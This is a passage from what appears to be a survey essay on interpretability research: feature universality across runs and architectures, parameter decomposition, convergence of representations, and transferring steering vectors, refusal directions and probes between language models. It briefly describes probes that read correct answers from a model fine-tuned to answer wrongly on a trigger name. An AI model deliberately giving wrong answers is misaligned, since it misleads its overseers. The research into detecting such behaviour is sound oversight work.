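The gender example is implausible, but the same thing happened with a plausible hypothesis about addition. Adding 27 and 64 involves carrying a one, and adding 18 and 11 does not. If a model has a variable for the carry, copying its value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to produce this effect in Llama 3.1 8B. A slightly more flexible map succeeded, but when the researchers deleted the two dimensions it used, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. The model apparently didn't need those dimensions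 to add, even though they could be used to change its answer. This is strong evidence but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a tighter restriction: the linear maps can't lengthen any vector. This should stop a map from amplifying a weak signal into a large effect. It wouldn't rule out the halfway rotation, because rotations don't change lengths.

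### Preferring the shortest description

Another reply is to allow complicated maps but penalise their description length. The cost of an explanation is then the number of bits needed to specify the map, plus the number needed to correct its mistakes:

total cost = *L*(map) + *L*(mistakes, given the map).

A penalty on complexity would count against a lookup table, which needs an entry for every case. The Pythia results suggest that such a penalty could help. An eight-layer map φ matched the algorithm to the 410-million-parameter model almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model had learned anything, while maps with one or two layers did so only later. We can therefore learn something about what the model has learned from the simplest map that works, but not from the mere existence of a map.

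This reply assumes that the network's real algorithm is the one with the shortest description in the researchers' chosen language. Switching languages can change each description's length by up to the length of a translator between the two languages, which may be more than the difference between two rival explanations. Ruthenis's plan to measure length in something like Python has the same problem. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation even in their tiny networks, and they doubt that having one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

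### Decomposing the weights

An alignment map can cheat because it may perform calculations that the network doesn't. Parameter decomposition limits this by splitting up the network's own weights. In the version that *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced, each weight matrix *W* becomes a sum of very simple matrices:

*W* ≈ Σ *U*_c *V*_cᵀ.

Each piece reads its input along one direction, *V*_c, and writes the result along another, *U*_c. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, train the pieces to meet four requirements:

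- Together, they add up to the original weights.
- As few of them as possible matter for any one input.
- Removing the others, in any combination, leaves the output the same.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

The training procedure enforces the third requirement by searching for the removals that would do the most damage. Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found interpretable pieces that spanned several attention heads, which other methods have struggled to handle.

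They also claim that parameter decomposition can readily be applied to any architecture. This is plausible, since the usual designs all have weight matrices, but a result on one small transformer doesn't establish it. The method also assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. If a future design used all of them on every input, there would be no separate parts to find.

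Decomposing the weights doesn't remove the dependence on the seed either. Bushnaq and colleagues ran their method with different seeds and measured how closely each vector matched its nearest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the *U* vectors and 0.52 for the *V* vectors, compared with 0.13 before training. For whole pieces, which combine the two, it was 0.28. Transcoders, which are small networks trained to imitate a layer's effect on activations, reached 0.81 with their usual training. Transcoders trained to preserve the model's final output instead, as in parameter decomposition, reached 0.44 or lower.

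Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these figures. They suspect there may be no single correct decomposition, because neural networks can often implement the same behaviour in many ways, and there may also be many ways to explain it. If so, a better algorithm would not remove the ambiguity, and researchers would have to look for what all faithful decompositions have in common.

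*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces computation by decomposing only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of inputs. This should make larger models easier to study, but it leaves the mechanisms for all other inputs unexamined, so it can't rule out that some of them are dangerous.

### Proving recovery up to a linear map

If researchers could prove that the evidence determines the answer, they would not need to rely on repeated runs. A limited result of this kind follows from how most language models compute their final output. Whatever its architecture, such a model turns the text *x* into a vector *f*(*x*), then scores each possible next word *y* by *g*(*y*) · *f*(*x*), where *g*(*y*) is a fixed vector for that word. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities.

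Suppose a second model has vectors *f*′ and *g*′ of the same lengths and gives exactly the same probabilities for every text. The differences between its scores must then be the same too. For any word *y* and some reference word *y*₀,

(*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀)) · *f*(*x*) = (*g*′(*y*) − *g*′(*y*₀)) · *f*′(*x*).

With one equation for each of enough different words, this becomes *Af*(*x*) = *A*′*f*′(*x*), where the matrices *A* and *A*′ are the same for every text. If *A* is invertible, then

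*f*(*x*) = *A*⁻¹*A*′*f*′(*x*).

One model's final vectors are therefore a fixed linear function of the other's. This holds even if one model is a transformer and the other a state-space model, because the argument doesn't depend on how they compute *f*.

But real models never make exactly the same predictions. If *A* is almost non-invertible, small differences in prediction can become large differences in the vectors, just as a tiny change moved the solution of the two equations at the start. The argument also applies only to the last step, so it doesn't constrain how earlier layers represent anything. A linear map can also mix concepts, so if one model stores a gear's speed and temperature separately, the other could store two different mixtures of them. This would resemble Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that the subspace of unstable features was reproducible but the individual directions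 were not.

Getting this far is harder with the variables inside a system. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) tests a method for recovering hidden factors that are not specified in advance. In linear simulations with 64 variables and six factors, a linear fit from the recovered factors explained nearly 90% of the variation in the true ones. When both kinds of relationship in the simulation were non-linear, the method could recover the factors only up to an arbitrary invertible transformation, which could scramble them in a way that nobody could undo in practice.

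*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains why agreement under interventions doesn't remove this ambiguity. If an algorithm is an exact abstraction of a network, it remains one after any invertible re-encoding of the network's variables. This helps researchers carry an abstraction over to a system that encodes things differently, but it also means that agreement alone can't show where in the network a variable is. To locate it, researchers must also require each variable in the algorithm to have its own separate block of the network.

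After the chemotaxis test, Wentworth suggested adding the requirement that a system's concepts correspond to things in its environment. This could help to choose between a gear's speed and an arbitrary mixture of speed and temperature, if the environment favours one of them. It would not rule out the false link between gender and verbs, because a subject's gender and a verb's number are both real properties of sentences. The mistake is about how the model uses those properties, which researchers can discover only by studying the model.

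## Do different architectures learn the same features?

To test the premise that minds converge, researchers can train two networks, look for features in each and count the matches. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network often find different features, so the count is most informative when compared with the count for two such autoencoders, or for two training runs of one design. Most of the evidence concerns the three smallest differences between systems: training run, size and architecture.

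### From neurons to features

In 2015, Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues trained several image networks with the same architecture from different random starting weights and looked for neurons that responded to the same images. Only some features appeared reliably in several networks. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar features and circuits form across different networks, and supported it with similarities between the early layers of different image networks.

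Early layers may be an easy case for finding shared features, since almost any network that processes photographs needs to detect edges. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites an older experiment consistent with this, in which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi tested whether parts of one trained network could replace parts of another. They found that early convolutional layers were more interchangeable than later ones.

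Single neurons matched much less well across language models. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from different random starts and found that only 1–5% of neurons were common to the models. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared a transformer's neurons with their closest equivalents in Mamba, a state-space model, and found almost no similarity.

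Networks seem to spread features over many neurons, and two networks could spread the same feature in different ways. These results are therefore weaker evidence against universality than they would be if neurons were the units of meaning. Later researchers instead compared the features that sparse autoencoders find, or the pattern of similarities among a network's responses to many inputs. Image networks are a partial exception. In 2023, Amil Dravid and colleagues reported "Rosetta neurons", single units that respond to similar visual concepts in networks with different architectures, tasks and training data.

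### Two runs, one rotation apart

Two networks could hold the same features in different coordinates. For example, one network might represent "this text is French" along the first axis of a two-dimensional space and "this is a question" along the second, so a French question sits at (1, 1). In another network, the French direction might be (0.6, 0.8) and the question direction (−0.8, 0.6), so the same question sits at (−0.2, 1.4). Angles and distances are the same in both networks, but a tool that reads the first coordinate as "French" would return −0.2 in the second network instead of 1.

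McCann (2026), an independent researcher, argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that this is the usual relationship between two training runs of a transformer. To find the rotation, he runs both models on the same text and records their activations as matrices *A* and *B*, with one row for each position in the text. He then uses a standard formula, orthogonal Procrustes, to find the rotation or reflection *R* that minimises

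‖*BR* − *A*‖.

He tested this on a toy transformer with about 104,000 parameters, which tracks how deeply brackets are nested and whether they match, and on nine public training runs of Pythia 70M. For each model, he trained a sparse autoencoder on one run and applied it to another. He scored the reconstructions by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. Without the rotation, the scores were below 0 at every internal layer of the toy model and in the deeper layers of Pythia. The rotation raised them to 0.97–0.99 in the toy model and 0.85–0.99 in Pythia.

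The rotations were about as large as random ones. In Pythia's 512-dimensional space, the average distance between a random rotation and no rotation at all is about 32.00, and the distance for McCann's was 31.99. Two runs therefore appear to have no coordinates in common, apart from their shared design.

The reconstruction scores are weaker evidence of shared features than they look. In the toy model, the same autoencoders scored 0.94–0.98 on random noise that had the same mean and covariance as real activations. A rotation could therefore produce a high score by aligning the overall shape of two sets of activations, whatever features they contained.

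McCann's comparison of when features fire is more informative. For each feature in Pythia, he correlated its strength on one run's activations with its strength on another's, across the same text. Before the rotation, the average correlation was at most 0.08. After it, the average was between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, and between 15% and 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. So a rotation recovers much of what two runs share, but many features still fire on different inputs. This result is much weaker than McCann's claim that the runs compute the same function up to a rotation.

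The agreement between features also did not extend to the mechanisms that use them. In the toy model, McCann disabled each of ten components in one run, measured the damage, and used the results to predict the damage in another run. The predictions and measurements correlated at only 0.52–0.69, even after he had aligned the two networks.

One of McCann's findings doesn't fit the rotation account. Before any rotation, the decoder vectors of two Pythia autoencoders matched with an average cosine similarity of 0.91–0.93. If the features pointed in randomly rotated directions, the best match for one of them among 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions would usually have a similarity below 0.2. McCann concludes that the decoders align while the encoders don't, but a rotation of the activations should affect both. Perhaps the autoencoders started from the same random weights and stayed close to them,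 which is the kind of problem Paulo and Belrose suspected in Gemma Scope.

Coordinates can also change within one training run. An autoencoder trained on an early checkpoint of Pythia scored 0.91 on that checkpoint and −0.86 on the finished model, and a rotation raised the second score to 0.73. This result comes from a single pair of checkpoints at one layer. If it is typical, an interpretability tool could fail on the network it was built for after that network is trained further.

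### A transformer and a state-space model

A rotation can only relate spaces with the same number of dimensions, and networks with different architectures often have spaces of different dimensions. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by ignoring coordinates and comparing when features activate.

They chose two models that were alike in most other respects. Pythia 160M is a transformer with 12 layers, and their Mamba model has 130 million parameters and 24 layers. Both learned from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and both split text into the same tokens (words and fragments of words). The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features at every layer of each model, then recorded the strength of every feature on a million tokens of other text. For a Pythia feature with strengths *v*ᵢ, the score is its highest correlation with any Mamba feature, *w*ⱼ:

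ρᵢ = maxⱼ corr(*v*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ).

They calculated the same score for two easier comparisons.

| What differed | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the autoencoder's training | 0.81 |
| The transformer's training run | 0.76 |
| The architecture | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 appears even when both autoencoders are trained on the same network. Retraining the transformer lowers the score by a further 0.05, and switching to Mamba lowers it by another 0.02. For over 60% of Pythia's features, switching to Mamba made almost no difference to the score. Wang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with RWKV, which has a recurrent memory, and report that the results supported the same conclusion.

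The design of the comparison makes 0.74 look better than it is. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each Pythia feature had about 590,000 candidate matches in Mamba, compared with about 295,000 in another Pythia model. A larger pool can only raise the best correlation, so the true drop in correlation from changing architecture may be somewhat larger than 0.02.

The features that matched most closely, with correlations near 1, mostly respond to one particular token, such as a comma, a digit or a prefix. Any network that reads the same tokens has to distinguish them, so these matches are poor evidence that minds converge on abstractions. More complex features mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8. When the researchers inspected these pairs, they found that the two features often shared a theme but differed in which examples activated them most strongly. Complex features also matched less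 well than single-token ones between two runs of Pythia, so the architecture isn't the main reason for their lower scores.

Features also appear in a similar order in the two models. A Pythia feature's best match in Mamba tends to be about the same fraction of the way through the network.

Wang and colleagues also found that Mamba, which has no attention heads, has a circuit that continues repeated sequences as a transformer's induction heads do. The two circuits have analogous structures but differ in one step. Mamba often writes information about a token into its running memory at the next position, because a small convolution mixes neighbouring tokens first. A researcher who looked for the information at the token's own position, as in a transformer, could miss it.

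### Does the 2026 Mamba paper disagree?

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report much less overlap between Mamba and a transformer in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*. They give an activation similarity of 0.78 and a functional similarity of 0.23, and say that 5% of features can transfer between the architectures. They conclude that features that look alike often encode different information.

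The two papers' results may be compatible if the similarity measures are what their names suggest. Activation similarity presumably measures whether features fire on the same inputs, as Wang and colleagues' correlation does, and 0.78 is close to their 0.74. Functional similarity presumably measures whether features have the same effect on the output. If a feature that responds to "Paris" helped one network name the country and another choose a verb, the two features would have high activation similarity but low functional similarity. Wang and colleagues' main score would not detect this difference.

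But these are guesses, because the appendix paragraph that reports all three figures doesn't define them, and the paper's list of evaluation metrics omits them. It is also unclear what makes a feature count as transferable.

The studies also differ in design. Mohan and colleagues compared Mamba with GPT-2 Small trained on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, so the training text changed along with the architecture. Their autoencoders compress 768 activations into 230 numbers, whereas Wang and colleagues expanded theirs into 24,576. Mohan and colleagues describe these 230 numbers as a compact summary of the activations rather than a large dictionary of single-meaning features. A low rate of transfer between such summaries would not show that the underlying features differ.

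The paper documents more fully how the networks function differently when parts associated with factual knowledge are disabled. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model gives the right answer a lower probability. On questions about capital cities, disabling these parts raised Mamba's perplexity from 40 to 231 but lowered the transformer's from 121 to 79. The researchers take this as a sign that Mamba concentrates knowledge in fewer places. However, the transformer started with higher perplexity on all nine kinds of question, which suggests it had less knowledge to lose.

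The papers don't clearly conflict. Wang and colleagues' comparison is better documented, and it supports the claim that small transformers and state-space models trained on the same text have many features that fire on the same inputs. Whether the networks use those features in the same way is mostly untested outside the induction circuit. One test would be to suppress matched features in both networks and check whether their predictions change in the same direction.

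### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the much broader hypothesis that as networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on a common representation of the underlying world, whether they learn from text, images or sound. If the hypothesis is right, future systems should resemble one another more than today's do, which could make it easier to carry interpretability results from one to another.

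Their main evidence came from a score based on nearest neighbours. Take *n* images with captions, and give the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each item *i*, find the *k* other items whose representations are most similar to it in the vision model, *N*_A(*i*), and the *k* most similar in the language model, *N*_B(*i*). The item's score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

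*s*ᵢ = |*N*_A(*i*) ∩ *N*_B(*i*)| / *k*.

The overall score is the average over all items. It works for any two networks because it does not compare their coordinates, and rotating either space does not change the score. It also does not measure how far away the neighbours are.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia with *k* = 10, and reported that stronger language models agreed better with vision models. But they found only a weak trend with CKA, an established measure that compares all the similarities at once.

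Koepke and colleagues examined what the score measures in such a small collection. If the collection contains only two pictures of cars, both models will match them to each other, because nothing closer is available. In a collection with thousands of cars, the vision model may match a car to another in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one about the same make, so the models disagree even though both matches are sensible.

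A repeat of the test compared DINOv2, a vision model, with OpenLlama, a language model. With 1,024 image-text pairs, the score was 0.135, so an average item had 1.35 of its ten neighbours in common, against about 0.1 by chance. With 15 million candidate neighbours, the score fell to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every twelve items. That is still far above chance, which also falls as the collection grows. Scores stayed stable for pairs of models that both processed images or both processed text, so a larger collection doesn't always lower agreement.

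The models still agreed at a coarser level. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, however large the collection grew, agreement between vision and language models held steady. They conclude that the two kinds of model agree about broad categories but arrange the details within each category differently. Neither stronger language models nor richer captions closed the gap.

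That conclusion is stronger evidence against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis than against the natural abstraction hypothesis. The natural abstraction hypothesis says that different minds converge on concepts such as "car", which doesn't require them to agree on which of a thousand cars most resembles a given one. But an AI system's dangerous plans might depend on finer distinctions than "car", and the evidence that vision and language models converge on those is weak.

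The trend towards closer alignment in stronger models is the part of the hypothesis most relevant to future agents, and it has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues found that alignment with vision stopped rising for recent language models in the original set-up. When they used a million candidate neighbours, the link between a language model's strength and its alignment was much weaker than Huh and colleagues had reported.

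### Calibrated scores

Model size can also distort similarity scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that making a network deeper or wider can raise its scores even if its representations have not become more like those of the network it is compared with. To correct for this, they randomly shuffle the items in one network's results, which breaks the correspondence between the two networks. The scores after many shuffles indicate what networks of those sizes would get if they were unrelated, and only a score above that baseline counts as agreement.

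After this correction, most of the apparent convergence disappeared on measures that compare whole representations. Items still had similar neighbours in different networks, even between vision and language models, but the distances between those neighbours no longer matched. Gröger and colleagues suggest replacing the hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods.

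Koepke and colleagues doubt that this surviving agreement is local. In a collection of about a thousand items, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, which they regard as a coarse category. They think Gröger and colleagues found the same broad agreement as their own study did.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tested 204 pairs of models and varied how closely two models had to agree on the similarity of a pair of items. When the requirement was loose, larger vision models still tended to align better after calibration, both among near neighbours and in a measure of overall structure. As the requirement tightened, alignment fell substantially and the advantage of larger models faded. Models may therefore share some structure beyond the nearest neighbours without having matching distances. This is a weaker similarity than if one space were a rotation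 of the other, because rotations preserve every distance.

Researchers have not agreed on what would count as convergence. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that four studies used different criteria and reached conflicting conclusions about the same models. Barez and colleagues likewise describe the evidence for strong universality as fragile. Separately trained models seem to share rough groupings, but claims that they share a single representation seem to depend heavily on the score used.

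### What causes the agreement?

Even strong agreement between two networks would not show that the world caused it. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) gives a version of the hypothesis that makes the proposed cause explicit. It assumes a space of hidden states of the world, with separate processes that turn each state into an image, a sentence or some other kind of data. Networks would then agree because each recovers the hidden state from its data, up to some transformation of the coordinates.

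Networks could also learn the same features because they were trained on the same text or the same human-supplied labels, or because similar training procedures favour similar solutions. In these cases, a future agent with different data or training may not share the features. If networks learn the same features because those features reflect the world, a future agent should learn them too, as long as it has to deal with the same parts of the world.

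The comparisons so far each leave several causes in place.

| Comparison | What differed | What the networks still shared |
|---|---|---|
| McCann: runs of Pythia 70M | Random start | Text, architecture, training procedure |
| Wang and colleagues: Pythia and Mamba | Architecture | Text, tokens |
| Mohan and colleagues: Mamba and GPT-2 | Architecture, text | Human language |
| Koepke and colleagues: DINOv2 and OpenLlama | Kind of data, training task | Transformer design, subjects that interest people |

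All these networks also learned by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce errors.

The comparison between vision and language models comes closest to isolating the world itself as the cause of the similarity. DINOv2 learned from images without captions or labels, and OpenLlama learned from text alone, so shared training text can't explain why they group things similarly. But people still chose what to photograph and what to write about, and they wrote the captions used in the test. Captions mention what people find worth mentioning, so the score doesn't measure how similarly the models represent anything else in the picture.

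The test inputs can produce agreement too. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that models alone are unlikely to explain alignment, because a representation depends on both the trained model and its input data. Two photographs with nearly identical pixels may have similar representations even in networks with random weights. The permutation test doesn't remove this effect, because shuffling breaks the link with the inputs altogether. Researchers could measure the effect by scoring pairs of untrained networks on the same images, then count only the agreement that training adds.

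Each of the other causes suggests an experiment that changes it and holds the rest fixed:

- For shared text, researchers could repeat the Pythia and Mamba comparison with each model trained on a separate collection, perhaps in different languages. If the match between complex features fell sharply, the common text was responsible for much of it.
- For human labels, they could train networks on the same photographs with ordinary categories, with arbitrary ones that put mugs and zebras together, and with none. Features that appear in all three cases don't depend on the labels.
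- For the training procedure, they could compare networks trained by gradient descent with small networks that an evolutionary search produced. Brains offer a natural comparison, but human brains also learn from human culture.

Researchers could test whether the environment causes different architectures to learn the same features by changing the environment in a simulation. They could train several architectures on a simulated gas in which energy is conserved, then alter the rules so that a different quantity is conserved. If every architecture switched to representing the new quantity, the environment would be the best explanation. The new quantity could be one that people have no word for, so the experiment would also separate the environment's influence from that of human concepts.

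The belief-state experiments come close to this, since the geometry inside the transformers followed the hidden process that generated their data, which included no human text. But the experiments used only one architecture and tiny processes.

There is even less evidence about systems that learn by acting. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have studied the hypothesis in images and language but have largely not explored it in networks that predict the results of actions. An agent that pushes objects around gets information that photographs and text can't provide, such as which changes it can cause. It might therefore learn abstractions that networks trained only on photographs or text lack, even when both learn about the same world.

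## Do methods and tools built on one model work on another?

Two networks can share features without sharing the coordinates or components that researchers use to find them. Researchers who move from a transformer to a new architecture therefore need to know whether their methods still give correct results when repeated from scratch, and whether they can reuse any tools they built for the transformer.

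### Transformer methods on recurrent networks

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three interpretability methods developed for transformers on networks that keep a running memory instead of using attention. It tested two on both Mamba and RWKV, and the third only on Mamba.

One method steers a model by adding a vector to its activations. The researchers took two-choice questions about a behaviour, such as whether the model would consent to being changed. They recorded the activations *h* when the answer showed the behaviour and when it showed the opposite, and calculated

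*v* = mean(*h* | behaviour) − mean(*h* | opposite).

Adding a multiple of *v* while the model runs should make the behaviour more likely, and subtracting one should make it less likely. This worked on both recurrent networks without adapting the method to their design, though the effect was often weaker than on transformers. The fairest comparison is between Mamba and BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. The largest change in the probability of any behaviour was 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and some behaviours hardly changed in either.

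Paulo and his co-authors had expected recurrent networks to be easier to steer, because so much information has to pass through a small memory. They therefore designed a version of the method that adds a vector to the memory itself. It also worked, but using both versions together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. They suggest this is because steering the activations already changes the memory.

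Another method, the tuned lens, extracts a model's provisional next-word prediction at each layer. It applies a learned linear adjustment to the layer's activations, then uses the model's own final step to turn the result into word probabilities. The predictions improved steadily from layer to layer in Mamba and RWKV, as they do in transformers. But in Mamba's earliest layers the lens returned the latest input word, because Mamba uses the same table of vectors for input and output words. Some transformers also use one table for both, so the difference doesn't come from Mamba's memory.

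For the third method, the researchers fine-tuned models to answer incorrectly when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and correctly when "Alice" did. They then trained linear probes on easy questions with Alice. In Mamba, as in BTLM, these probes usually picked out the correct answer to hard questions with Bob, even though the model gave the wrong one.

All three methods read or write the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV also have. Paulo and colleagues explain that the tuned lens conceptually requires no other feature of a transformer. Their results are therefore good evidence that these methods don't need attention, but weak evidence about whether the methods would work on a future design without a residual stream.

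Methods that read attention patterns can't run unmodified on Mamba, which has no attention patterns. Ameen Ali, Itamar Zimerman and Lior Wolf found a way to calculate how much information Mamba's memory brings from each earlier word to a later one. The result can be displayed much like an attention map, according to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* by Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau. The calculation is derived from Mamba's equations, so another architecture would need its own calculation.

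### Experts, diffusion and world models

Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems, but methods can also run into trouble on modified transformers. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router in each layer sends each word to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Researchers can still copy an activation from one run into another and see how the output changes, but the copied activation may also lead the router to choose different experts. It is then unclear whether the copied information or the change of experts caused the effect. Holding the router's choices fixed would separate the two, but would put the model in a state it might never reach by itself.

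Masked diffusion language models differ more from the usual design. Most language models write one word after another, but these start with hidden words and fill them in over several steps. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that activation steering can effectively change how readily such a model refuses requests, so the basic idea carried over. However, because the model revisits the whole text at every step, researchers have to decide at which steps and positions to add the steering vector.

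Networks that predict how an environment will change needed new interpretability software. Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Lens, Many Worlds* that most interpretability methods consist of reading an activation, sometimes overwriting it, and observing the effect. These steps should be possible in any network, but the standard software assumes a transformer that processes text. It cannot represent an action, a step in an environment or an imagined future.

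Their replacement, WorldModelLens, requires every model to provide four functions, which set the starting state, encode an observation, sample from that encoding, and advance the state by one step. Other functions, such as predicting rewards, are optional. Researchers can then write an analysis once and run it on any model that has the functions it needs. They can also overwrite an activation and replay the model's prediction of the future, which the language-model software was not built to do.

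Challagundla and colleagues have connected nine models to this software but demonstrated the full set of analyses on only one, I-JEPA. The part of I-JEPA they studied is itself a vision transformer. They compared the image patches that received the most attention with those that most affected the model's predictions, and found no clear positive relationship in three of the four layers. A common interface makes it easier to run a method on a new model, but researchers still have to check whether the results are correct.

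### When a method runs but gives the wrong answer

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attribution methods on one convolutional network and seven vision transformers, using the same 1,000 images. Attribution methods highlight the parts of an image responsible for a classification.

Grad-CAM, one of the best-known methods, was designed for convolutional networks. Near its output, such a network has a set of coarse maps, *A*ₖ, each recording how strongly some learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight, αₖ, according to how much strengthening it would raise the score of the chosen class. The heatmap is

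max(0, Σ αₖ*A*ₖ).

This assumes that a position in the map still corresponds to the same position in the image. The table gives two tests of that assumption: how often the heatmap's highest point fell inside a box around the object, and how much of the heatmap fell on the object.

| Network | How it combines parts of the image | Peak inside the box | Share on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 98% | 58% |
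| ViT-B/16 | Attention across the whole image | 93% | 56% |
| Swin-B | Attention within small windows | 100% | 51% |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention, a cheaper approximation | 55% | 27% |
| Random heatmap | – | 61% | 18% |

On EfficientViT-B2, the Grad-CAM peak did slightly worse than a random point. The user had no warning, because the network's maps have the same dimensions as Swin-B's and Grad-CAM ran normally. EfficientViT-B2's linear attention lets every position use information from the whole image. Nishankar and colleagues think this spreads information about the object across the map and puts the peak in the wrong place.

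They also ranked the methods on each network and compared the rankings. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17. Knowing which method works best on a convolutional network therefore doesn't help much in choosing one for the newer designs.

Two attention-based methods could run properly only on ViT-B/16, because the published versions don't handle other kinds of attention. Methods that alter the image and observe the output ran on every network. But one of them, which covers part of the image at a time, put its peak inside the box from 66% to 96% of the time, depending on the network.

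A heatmap that misses the object can still be correct. If a classifier recognises dolphins by the water around them, the heatmap should highlight the water. Reliance on background probably doesn't explain the result for EfficientViT-B2, since heatmaps from two other methods peaked inside the box 92% of the time. Differences in network size, from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, may account for part of the variation.

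### Translating a finished tool

Even when a method works on every model, repeating it takes time and often labelled examples. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested whether researchers could instead translate a finished tool from one model to another. They used 11 language models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model could be the source or the target, which gave 11 × 10 = 110 ordered pairs.

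For each pair, they ran the same prompts through both models and recorded the activations at the last word. Let *X* be the source's activations and *Y* the target's, with one row per prompt and the averages subtracted. Ridge regression finds the matrix *W* that minimises

‖*Y* − *XW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖².

The first term penalises errors in predicting the target's activations. The second penalises large weights, which helps keep the map from fitting noise. Unlike a rotation, *W* can relate activation spaces of different sizes, and fitting it doesn't require labelled prompts.

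The first tool was a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding it makes a model refuse requests it would normally answer. The researchers measured how much of this effect a carried direction reproduced:

*R* = (*E*_carried − *E*₀) / (*E*_own − *E*₀),

where *E*₀ is the refusal rate on harmless prompts with nothing added, *E*_own the rate with the target's own direction, and *E*_carried the rate with the carried one. If these are 2%, 82% and 42%, for example, recovery is 40/80, or 50%. One model's own direction didn't work well enough to provide a reference, so the refusal results cover 100 pairs.

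Another tool is a correctness direction, the average difference between a model's activations on correct and incorrect answers to 50 labelled questions. Researchers use it to choose among the possible answers to a new question. They tested it on ARC, a set of science questions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The last tool is a probe for whether a film review is positive or negative.

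How well the tools worked in the target depended on which prompts the researchers used to fit the map. The first three columns of results show recovery, and the last shows the probe's accuracy. The targets' own probes averaged 89.5%, and guessing would score 50%.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 general questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
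| General questions and relevant prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| General questions and similar prompts from other collections | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School mathematics only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| General questions, with a random source direction | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

For refusal, the relevant prompts mixed harmful and harmless instructions, and the regression was run without labels separating them. Sixteen of each were enough to recover 102% on average, though the worst run recovered only 44%. A negative figure means the target's answers were worse with the transferred tool than without it.

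The 102% recovery comes from the main test, which used one steering strength for each target. Recovery across all the strengths tested was 95%, so the 102% figure doesn't show that a direction carried over from another model is better than the target's own.

One target, Llama-3.1-70B, normally answers a request to name three jobs in computer programming. When the researchers added its own refusal direction, it declined to help. When they instead added a refusal direction carried over from Qwen2.5-7B through the general map, it still answered. After they added relevant prompts to the map, the carried-over direction produced the same refusal as Llama's own direction.

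Random directions, including ones sent through the same map, recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect. Flexible maps can produce false matches, but the researchers fitted this one only to predict activations, not to cause refusals. The result is good evidence that the two models have corresponding directions, but weaker evidence that they compute refusals in the same way, since different mechanisms could respond similarly to the same intervention.

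When the map included relevant prompts, the models' sizes and families made little difference to how well refusal directions transferred. A direction from the 1-billion-parameter Llama recovered 101% of the effect in the 70-billion-parameter one, and a direction from the larger model recovered 96% in the smaller. On ARC, however, directions from the two smallest models sometimes transferred poorly.

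Translating a tool isn't always worthwhile. With labels for the same 16 prompts of each kind, researchers could build a refusal direction directly in the target model that recovered 97%. Translation was more useful for sentiment, where a probe translated using a map fitted on data that included ten unlabelled reviews was about nine percentage points more accurate than one built in the target from ten labelled reviews.

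Armstrong and colleagues used the correctness and sentiment tools only to read the target model, not to steer its behaviour. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the best direction for reading a property differed from the best one for changing the model's behaviour. A tool that transfers well for one purpose may therefore do worse at the other.

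### Directions the map has never seen

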